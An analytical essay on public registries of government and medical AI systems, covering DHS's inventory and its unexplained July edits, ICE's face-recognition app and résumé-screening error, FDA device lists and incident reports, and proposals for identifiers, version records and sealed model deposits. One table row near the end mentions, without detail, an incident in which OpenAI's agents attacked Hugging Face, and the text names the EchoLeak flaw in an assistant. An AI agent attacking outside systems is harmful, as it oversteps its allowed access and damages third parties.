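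The app first appeared in the inventory on 28 January 2026, with one entry for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and one for Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the matching systems. Both entries gave a start date in May 2025, so agents had been using the app for eight months before the public could read an entry about it. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* described the inventory as the first official confirmation that the app relied on technology from NEC, a Japanese company.

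In its entry, DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, ICE had not finished any of the nine items on risks and safeguards. The "pre-deployment testing" was still in progress, although the app was in daily use. ICE wrote that it would identify the potential impacts during the impact assessment, which was also in progress. The answer about training operators repeats the one about monitoring, apparently by mistake. This did not yet breach OMB's rules, which gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the tool.

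Journalists made good use of the entries. Biometric Update read ICE's entry alongside several of CBP's and concluded that agents on the street were using the same systems that check travellers at airports and borders, a connection that no single entry describes. Members of Congress had asked ICE whether it had tested the app before using it, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, found a partial answer in the inventory: ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind it.

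The day after the inventory came out, Senators Warner and Kaine asked the DHS inspector general to investigate the department's technology purchases. MeriTalk does not report that they relied on the inventory. Hendrix mentions an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit over stops in Minnesota, some involving face recognition, but does not connect it with the inventory either, so the inventory's value in court is unproven.

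Reporters found more serious information in other federal records. Wired's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* used such records to report that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) used different federal records to establish the size of the databases the app uses.

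According to Hendrix, 404 Media also documented a raid in which the app misidentified the same woman twice. The table compares ICE's January entry with the information an investigator would need in order to explain those two errors.

| Question | ICE's January entry | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System and responsibility | ICE uses the app, CBP runs the matching and NEC supplies technology | Who decides how close a match must be |
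| 2. Version | Start date only | The matching software and settings in use that day |
| 3. Purpose and data | Confirming identities in the field; faces, fingerprints and documents | The databases the app searched |
| 4. Known risks and tests | Testing and impact assessment in progress | Error rates, especially for photographs taken outdoors |
| 5. Input and output in this case | Nothing | Both photographs, the matches returned and their scores |
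| 6. People and safeguards | Training, fail-safe and appeals unfinished | What the agents saw on the screen and did next |
| 7. Other uses | A reference to CBP's entry | A list of every office with access |

The investigator could not tell from the entry whether a poor photograph, a wrong record or a loose matching threshold had caused the errors. But in the entry ICE calls the app's results "possible matches", which might help the woman's lawyer because, according to Hendrix, ICE had claimed that they were a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status.

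DHS later updated the entry. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that by 12 June, ICE's answer about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights was "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". The entry includes no monitoring results or error rate. A reader with both versions could at least ask ICE for the protocols and the date between January and June when it adopted them.

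### The résumé tool

By the time the January inventory appeared, NBC News had reported a serious error in ICE's recruitment. The agency, which was trying to hire 10,000 officers quickly, used an AI tool to find applicants with law enforcement experience. According to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, applicants with that experience took four weeks of online training, while the others were supposed to attend an eight-week course in person. The tool selected anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé, including compliance officers and people who hoped to become ICE officers, as Gizmodo explains. Many recruits therefore reached field offices without proper training. NBC's sources were two unnamed officials, who did not know how many recruits the error had affected.

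DHS's inventory listed ICE's "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool," which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. The tool had begun that same month. FedScoop could not tell whether it was the tool in NBC's story (*ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, 2026).

The dates suggest that the listed tool was not the faulty one. ICE was using the faulty tool in mid-autumn 2025, and Futurism reports that the error was discovered at about the same time, two or three months before the listed tool began operating. The descriptions also differ, since the faulty tool sorted recruits by experience and the listed tool scored candidates. But the only date required on the form for a deployed tool is when it became operational, so ICE could have tried the GPT-4 tool in the autumn and entered the January date, or stopped it after the error and started it again.

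The older form would have helped because, until 2025, agencies gave a separate date for each phase of a project, as well as the contract's identification number. OMB replaced the separate dates with a single one and dropped the contract number, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. The separate dates would have shown whether ICE began developing the listed tool in December, too late for it to have caused the autumn error. If development had begun in August, a journalist would still have needed the contract number and a way to match it to the tool that misread the résumés.

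The faulty tool may also never have had an entry. OMB defines a retired use as one that the agency listed in the previous year's inventory and has since discontinued. A tool that ICE started in the summer of 2025 and dropped before compiling the inventory would not fit that definition, so it could be missing from every yearly list.

ICE retired the listed tool within about six months. ICE must list it as retired in the next yearly inventory but can leave it out after that. The same applies to the "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since February 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. Someone who challenges one of those scores in a few years may have to find the entry in an old copy of the inventory.

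### The July update

DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, in a file dated 12 June. The revision filled in most of the missing safeguard fields but also changed other entries. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with January's. The table shows the main changes. TSA is the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers.

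| Use | January version | July version | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact, with safeguard fields filled in | Presumed high-impact but determined not; safeguard fields erased | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database (visa screening) | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not | Works as a search function; not a principal basis for decisions |
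| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed; safeguards "in-progress" | Pilot; safeguard fields erased | None |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment; no start date | Deployed since June 2025 | None reported |
| AskTSA (sorts and summarises queries) | Deployed since December 2024 | Entry deleted | None |
| Answer Engine (TSA screening) | Not labelled high-impact | High-impact, with safeguard fields filled in | None |

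Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that the first change might be the most troubling. CBP had done the work, he said, "but then deleted the evidence of it". He also complained that downgrades come with the least explanation even though they need the most. His colleague Quinn Anex-Ries wanted to know what had happened between the April deadline and July to tools whose safeguards DHS had not yet documented.

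Bowman objected to some edits, but he credited DHS with revising the inventory at all, thought the Answer Engine entry had become more honest, and called the new translation entry "what a good disclosure looks like". But the translation tool, which ICE uses in immigration interviews, had been running for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

The translation entry is also the best example of how an edit can serve as evidence. If the new start date is right, the January version was wrong when DHS published it, because the tool had already been in use for about seven months. Suppose ICE used the tool to interview an asylum seeker in February 2026 and a mistranslation damaged the case. A lawyer who checked the inventory that month would have concluded that ICE was not yet using the tool. With both versions, the lawyer could show that the mistake was DHS's and ask which interviews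 the tool had translated since June 2025.

The licence-plate change is harder to interpret. ICE may have reduced the tool to a small trial or corrected a wrong label. But pilots of limited size and length are exempt from the minimum safeguards, so the change also relieved ICE of a requirement it had not met in January. An investigator could check the new label by asking how many agents used the tool, and in how many places, before and after the change. DHS had reported the tool as operational since September 2025, which makes a short trial less likely.

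### What the rules allow

OMB's reporting rules probably allow many of these changes. Agencies must complete the safeguard fields only for deployed, high-impact uses, so an agency that stops labeling a tool high-impact or returns it to pilot status may leave them blank. OMB encourages agencies to update their public inventories during the year, and its reporting guidance does not require them to mark or explain the edits.

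The deletion of AskTSA is harder to justify. An agency may remove an entry that no longer meets the criteria for inclusion, and DHS may have decided that AskTSA was one of the routine uses, such as sorting incoming emails, that agencies can report collectively. If TSA had stopped using AskTSA, the rules required DHS to list it as retired.

Agencies may also withhold a use, or some of its details, when freedom-of-information law would let them keep the information secret, but not to hide an error or avoid embarrassment. In February 2025, DHS's inspector general found that the department had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face-recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

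DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment in January and July, so it has given no public explanation for most of the edits. It states its position on the labels only in the justifications it enters in the inventory. In October an ICE spokesperson said the agency's use of AI was "subject to applicable governance, use-case documentation, and reporting requirements" (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). The statement concerned a new surveillance contract and did not address the July changes.

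Outside reviewers disagree about the inventory partly because they assessed different things. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that the January version contained the required information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. An inventory can have every required field filled in and still contain very little information about how a tool performs.

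A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 may make later changes harder to follow, because it lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Bowman told Wilkinson that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no end date. However, the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, and OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver of the minimum safeguards. For uses withheld from the public, agencies must still publish the number of requirements they have waived. The summaries are worth saving along with the inventory, since a new waiver could explain why a safeguard has disappeared.

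### Saving and comparing copies

An investigator should save the whole inventory on the day of the first search, because a copy of one entry can't be used to show that another was later removed. It also helps to have a public web archive store the page, in case anyone claims that the investigator altered the copy or its date.

The comparison then has to run in both directions. Looking up each new entry in the old file shows changed fields and new uses, but finding deletions such as AskTSA's requires searching the new file for the old IDs. If an agency has removed the IDs, the next best way to match entries is by name, office and vendor.

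Fields can also disappear because OMB has changed the form. DHS's 2022 inventory gave little more than a summary and a stage for each use, while the 2024 form included questions about harmful effects, differences between demographic groups and appeals, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025). DHS left those three questions unanswered in 90% of cases. For high-impact uses, the 2025 form no longer included a question about significant differences in performance between groups. An answer may therefore be missing in January 2026 because OMB removed the question, but the fields that DHS erased in July were still on the form.

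An edit shows that the agency published two different statements, but not why it changed them or which one was true. CBP's erased answers are still evidence of what it claimed in January, and an investigator can ask for the tests and assessments behind them. If CBP replied that it had never carried out any, the January answers would be false.

Anyone who did not save a copy can look for earlier versions in several places. In February 2026, DHS had an online library of its inventories from 2022 to 2024. A public tool by Tech Policy Press, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, compares the January 2026 inventory with the July 2025 version. OMB combines the agencies' lists on GitHub, a site that records each change to a file. Government Executive (2026) reported that OMB had last updated the combined list on 14 April, about three months before DHS posted its edits, so the earlier wording should still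 be in the change history even if OMB has since replaced it.

Yearly copies are useful too, but they miss changes within the year. HHS, the US health department, links to its inventories for each year from 2022 to 2025 on one page. A reader could use such a series to spot an entry that disappears between years. For example, the Justice Department's 2023 inventory listed the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition software, but its 2024 inventory did not.

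The Dutch register's daily web archive is better for this purpose because a reader can look up old wording without having saved it beforehand. An outsider would need dated copies to notice an edit to a Chinese filing, and probably also to notice one in the EU database.

None of these arrangements requires anyone to explain an edit, whereas California requires large frontier developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks. Under a similar rule, CBP would have had to explain in July why its traveller identity tool was no longer listed as high-impact.

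## Linking registry entries to incident reports, logs and documents

A reader who compares two copies of the DHS inventory can see that an entry changed, but has to look elsewhere for records of the system's failures. US medical-device regulators already publish both a list of AI products and a database of incident reports, and several research teams have tried to link them.

### The device list, the identifier and the reports

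The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised since 1995. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) put the total at about 1,450 in June 2026. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reported that it had passed 1,600 by September.

Each row of the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* has a submission number that links to the authorisation record. That record contains few searchable details and a PDF summary, so Kavishwar and Lotter (2026) built their own search site, described in *FDA AI Search*. The FDA warns that the list is not exhaustive.

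Devices also have a second, more precise label, the unique device identifier (UDI). Manufacturers print this code on the packaging or, for software without packaging, show it on a start-up screen or in a menu. The first part identifies the manufacturer and model, and the second gives production details such as a lot or serial number.

The EU's medical-device regulation adapts this code to software. If a new or modified algorithm changes a product's performance, safety or interpretation of data, the manufacturer must change the first part of the product's code. A bug fix or security patch requires changing only the second part. The AI Act has no such rule for the reference in its database of high-risk systems.

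Incident reports go into a separate FDA database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report. Importers and facilities such as hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

### Joining the list to the reports

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, matched devices to reports by submission number. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, started from the FDA's clearance files. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched by device and manufacturer name, and added safety notices from 18 European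 countries. Reuters made its own count for an investigation that Tuoi Tre News reprinted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

| Study | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, cleared from 1995 to July 2023 | 489 reports, on 36 devices |
| Babic and colleagues | 823, cleared from 2010 to 2023 | 943 reports, on 20 types of device |
| Ren and colleagues | 903, authorised from 1995 to August 2024 | Reports or European notices for 77 devices |
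| Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News | 1,357 on the FDA's list | 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 |

The first two studies cover many of the same devices, but one found almost twice as many reports as the other. This is probably due more to how they matched devices to reports than to the slight difference in their dates. None of the three academic studies describes using the UDI. An investigator looking for a product's earlier failures should therefore search by both number and name.

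Finding no report or notice about a device is weak evidence that it is safe. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no match in either source. But matches are informative. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 39% of the devices with incident reports and 4% of those without. Part of this gap may arise because widely used devices attract more reports and recalls.

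The number of reports is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is. In Babic and colleagues' data, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. They suggest that the manufacturers of these devices may be more diligent about reporting. (The paper states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but in its own breakdown the four most-reported device types account for only 82%.) MAUDE also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

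### What the reports leave out about AI

All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Both details were missing more often than in reports on medical devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

Reuters found that only 115 of its 1,401 reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Even a report that seems to describe an AI error can be about something else. In 2019 a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient, who later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer filed the event as an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues' data included two reports classified as deaths. Both concerned users of the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, neither death had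 any known connection with it.

The form is also better suited to devices that break than to devices that make predictions. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still have been good. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, something is wrong, and no single patient's report would show it. MAUDE also has no way to report drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use.

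A submission number also doesn't establish which version was running. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

The TruDi Navigation System shows how much an investigator can learn by linking a product to its incident reports. Surgeons use it to track their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It was the subject of eight reports of malfunction or injury in about three years on the market without AI. After the company added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 more. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured. Two patients who had strokes sued, alleging that the AI contributed.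 The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection.

The rise in reports was a good reason to investigate, but it may partly reflect more operations or several reports about the same event. To test the patients' claim, an investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each, and a log of where the system had placed the instruments.

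### Matching press reports to registry entries

MAUDE reports often include the manufacturer's findings. The press articles in AI incident databases are more independent of the company and may draw on leaked documents, but journalists rarely know a product's registration number or version.

No study appears to have measured how many of these records match a registry entry. The table shows the results of checking this by hand for six incidents that journalists covered in detail.

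| Incident | What the press could name | Matching entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify misidentifies a woman twice | The app and the agency | Yes, by name: two entries in the DHS inventory |
| An ICE tool misreads recruits' résumés | The agency and the task | Doubtful: the listed résumé tool started later |
| DUO's selection of students for checks | The agency and the task | None when the story appeared |
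| Amsterdam's Smart Check shows bias in a trial | The model and the city | Yes, by city and task: "Researchworthiness" |
| Rotterdam's model flags too many young people and mothers | The city and the task | Yes, by city and task: one entry for at least four yearly models |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | The company and one of the two models | None for the unreleased model |

Three of the six incidents match a registry entry, but none of the matches identifies the system's version. Ordinary incidents would probably match less often, because these six attracted unusually persistent reporters. The matches also depended on knowing which public body was responsible, and knowing the responsible organisation would help little with a product that hundreds of private companies use.

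Investigators gathering evidence do best to use a record in an AI incident database to find the original articles and documents. The record can also show that someone publicly alleged a failure on a certain date, which helps establish what a company should have known. Database records don't measure how often a product fails, because famous companies get more coverage and one event can produce dozens of articles.

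Medical regulators have not solved the matching problem either. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed databases from 20 regulators. Most did not mark which devices used AI, and regulators typically kept approvals, incidents and recalls in separate databases. The same product could have different names in different countries. Ong and colleagues recommend standard identifiers, such as the unique device identifier (UDI), that link a product's versions to one another and to its other records.

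### A minimal record for investigators

A useful entry could be short. The table lists seven fields, the question each would help to answer, and the nearest existing example.

| Field | What it would answer | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier, shown to users | Which system it was and who is responsible | China's filing numbers; the UDI |
| Dated versions | Which version was running on the day | The EU's UDI rules for software |
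| Underlying model and its supplier | Who else may hold evidence; where else the fault may occur | Probably China's registrations for applications built on filed models |
| Who holds the logs, and for how long | Where to find what the system received and did | None among the registries |
| Test results for each version | What the provider knew beforehand | The instructions attached to EU entries |
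| History of edits to the entry | What the organisation declared, and when | The Dutch register's web archive |
| Linked incidents | Whether the same failure has happened before | Lin and colleagues' matching by submission number |

The identifier would do most of the work if it also appeared in decision letters, logs and incident reports.

The log field needs only a line or two. For the invented recruitment tool in Austria, it might read, "The software firm keeps logs of CVs and scores for six months. The employer keeps logs of recruiters' actions for six months." Reading this in March, the payroll clerk would have known to write to both companies before the September deadline.

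Each linked incident should have a status, such as "reported", "confirmed" or "another cause found". Without a status, the heart analysis would permanently look like a software failure.

The record has no field for human oversight because registers already cover it, and investigators have to learn what staff did in a particular case from interviews and case files.

For ICE's recruitment error, the record would have shown whether any version of the listed GPT-4 tool was running in the autumn of 2025, which FedScoop could not establish. If one was, investigators could have used the log field to find out whom to ask for the list of misclassified recruits. The record would not have helped if the faulty tool was a different one that ICE never registered.

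### Trade secrets and sealed deposits

Companies have a legitimate interest in hiding how a product works. A full list of versions, suppliers and test results could show a competitor which model a company bought, when it changed suppliers and where its product still performs badly. Secrecy already limits the evidence in medicine, where the FDA redacts incident reports to protect trade secrets. In the TruDi lawsuits, Reuters could not read important records because they were under a judge's protective order.

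The protective order is also an example of layered access, since the court and the parties can use records that the public cannot see. A registry could similarly publish the identifier and release dates but keep the supplier and full test reports non-public. Ong and colleagues suggest publishing a minimum set of data for every device and marking whatever the company has withheld. They argue that a manufacturer can protect the details of its technology and still be open about how well it performs. Marking withheld data also lets readers tell a withheld test from one that nobody carried out.

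A **sealed deposit** would protect the model itself. It could work as follows:

1. When a provider releases a version, it computes a hash, a short string of characters that software derives from a file. Changing the file even slightly produces a different hash.
2. It puts the hash in the registry and leaves the file with an independent custodian.
3. After a serious incident, a court or regulator orders the custodian to release the file to an expert.
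4. The expert computes the hash again. If it matches the one in the registry, nobody has altered the file since the deposit.

Such a deposit would help the Rotterdam mother who was interviewed in October 2019, because her lawyer needs that year's model rather than a later one. A matching hash would prove that the file was unchanged, but not that the city had used it to score the mother. Proving that would require the system to log the hash with every score. An expert might also need the surrounding software and data to run the model. A company that rents a model on someone else's servers has no file to deposit, so the duty would have to fall on the model's developer.

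Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep code, model files and some supplier details out of public view, but not to hide a version number, a release date or the name of the organisation that holds the logs.

### Help to attackers

Regulators could use a list of products that share a component to warn the products' owners, but attackers could use the same list to find targets. If a flaw like EchoLeak affected one version of a widely used assistant, an attacker could search the registry for every organisation that had not yet updated. Public bodies similarly argue that disclosure could help people commit fraud, as Rotterdam did when it refused to release its model file.

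A registry could delay publication until a fix exists, as with reports of frontier-model incidents. Alternatively, it could keep the exact components in its non-public part, but journalists and injured people would then lose one of the few ways to learn where else a system is in use.

A single break-in to a confidential database could expose every system in it. Ong and colleagues' proposal for linking medical databases would reduce this risk, because each regulator would keep its own sensitive data and exchange only standard descriptions with the others.

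For systems connected to the internet, the security argument justifies keeping exact component versions private, at least until the operator has installed a fix. The argument is weaker for fraud models, especially for inputs such as age that claimants cannot change. It does not apply to the identifier, because an attacker can learn almost nothing from it.

### Cost, and entries written by lawyers

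A small clinic or town has no spare staff to maintain a registry. The Paragon Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that hospitals will not widely adopt monitoring of AI devices if it costs too much or burdens staff. The institute would focus monitoring on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Industry groups want the FDA to rely on companies' existing quality systems instead of creating a new framework, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

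Some parts of the minimal record would take much more work than others. In an invented example, a small software firm updates its product every two weeks. Adding a version and a date takes 15 minutes per update, or six and a half hours a year. Repeating a two-day bias test for every update would take another 52 working days. Requiring new tests only after a change to the model or its purpose would avoid most of that testing, but someone would have to decide which changes count. The EU's rule for device identifiers is a reasonable starting point for that decision.

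Providers could also fill in most fields once for all their customers. A clinic would add only the product's identifier, the date the clinic started using it and a contact for its own logs. Cost would then be a weak objection to a short entry for a system that affects people's health or income, though it remains a serious objection to frequent testing and to registering harmless office tools.

Companies may also fill in every field and say very little, which is a harder problem. The FDA's experience supports this worry, even though the agency reviews devices before they reach the market. Lin and colleagues found that 47% of the public summaries omitted the study design and 91% included no bias assessment. After the FDA made recommendations on transparency and bias in 2021, the share of devices with a bias assessment rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, but the share with a reported safety assessment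 fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

Linking incidents to entries could make companies even more defensive, since those that report incidents most diligently would have the longest public lists. Showing the number of uses beside the number of incidents would make the comparison fairer, and the status labels would separate accusations from findings, but neither would persuade a company to volunteer damaging information.

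The best reply to this objection is for the registry to ask for facts that someone can check. An auditor can compare a version date with the provider's release records, or ask the named log holder for a sample. A sentence such as "we take appropriate measures against bias" is much harder to disprove. The objection still largely applies to descriptions of risk, and a registry that consists mainly of them may not be worth filling in.

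### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Critics could accept all these replies and still prefer to spend the money on incident reporting and keeping logs for longer. The Austrian payroll clerk would have gained more from logs kept for two years than from a perfect registry entry. Someone investigating TruDi would learn more from the instruments' recorded positions than from any description of the software.

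Active monitoring also competes for the same money. In late 2026 the FDA hired ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical safety, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory and publish the results through an online tool. Such a project might catch the model that assigns everyone an 80% risk, a flaw that neither a registry entry nor a single incident report could reveal.

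A monitoring programme's staffing needs are a drawback. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 people in the agency's main AI device unit had left or lost their jobs in 2025. A regulator that has lost so many staff may find a short registry easier to sustain than a monitoring programme.

The usual argument for registries here is that reports and logs also need an index. The device studies partly support this, because researchers had to match products by name or submission number and got very different totals. A hospital's log is also of little use to an investigator who does not know that the hospital used the product. These problems justify a shared identifier and a list of versions, which take little work to provide, but they hardly justify a long form about purposes and safeguards.

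If a government could adopt only one of these measures, longer log retention would probably help investigators most. But logs contain personal data, and European privacy law limits how long organisations may keep them. Auditors criticised DUO for keeping student data that later proved useful. A narrower duty, requiring a company to stop deleting the relevant logs as soon as it received a complaint, would avoid much of this conflict. The complaint would need to identify the system and the date, which an applicant could do by copying the identifier from the rejection letter.
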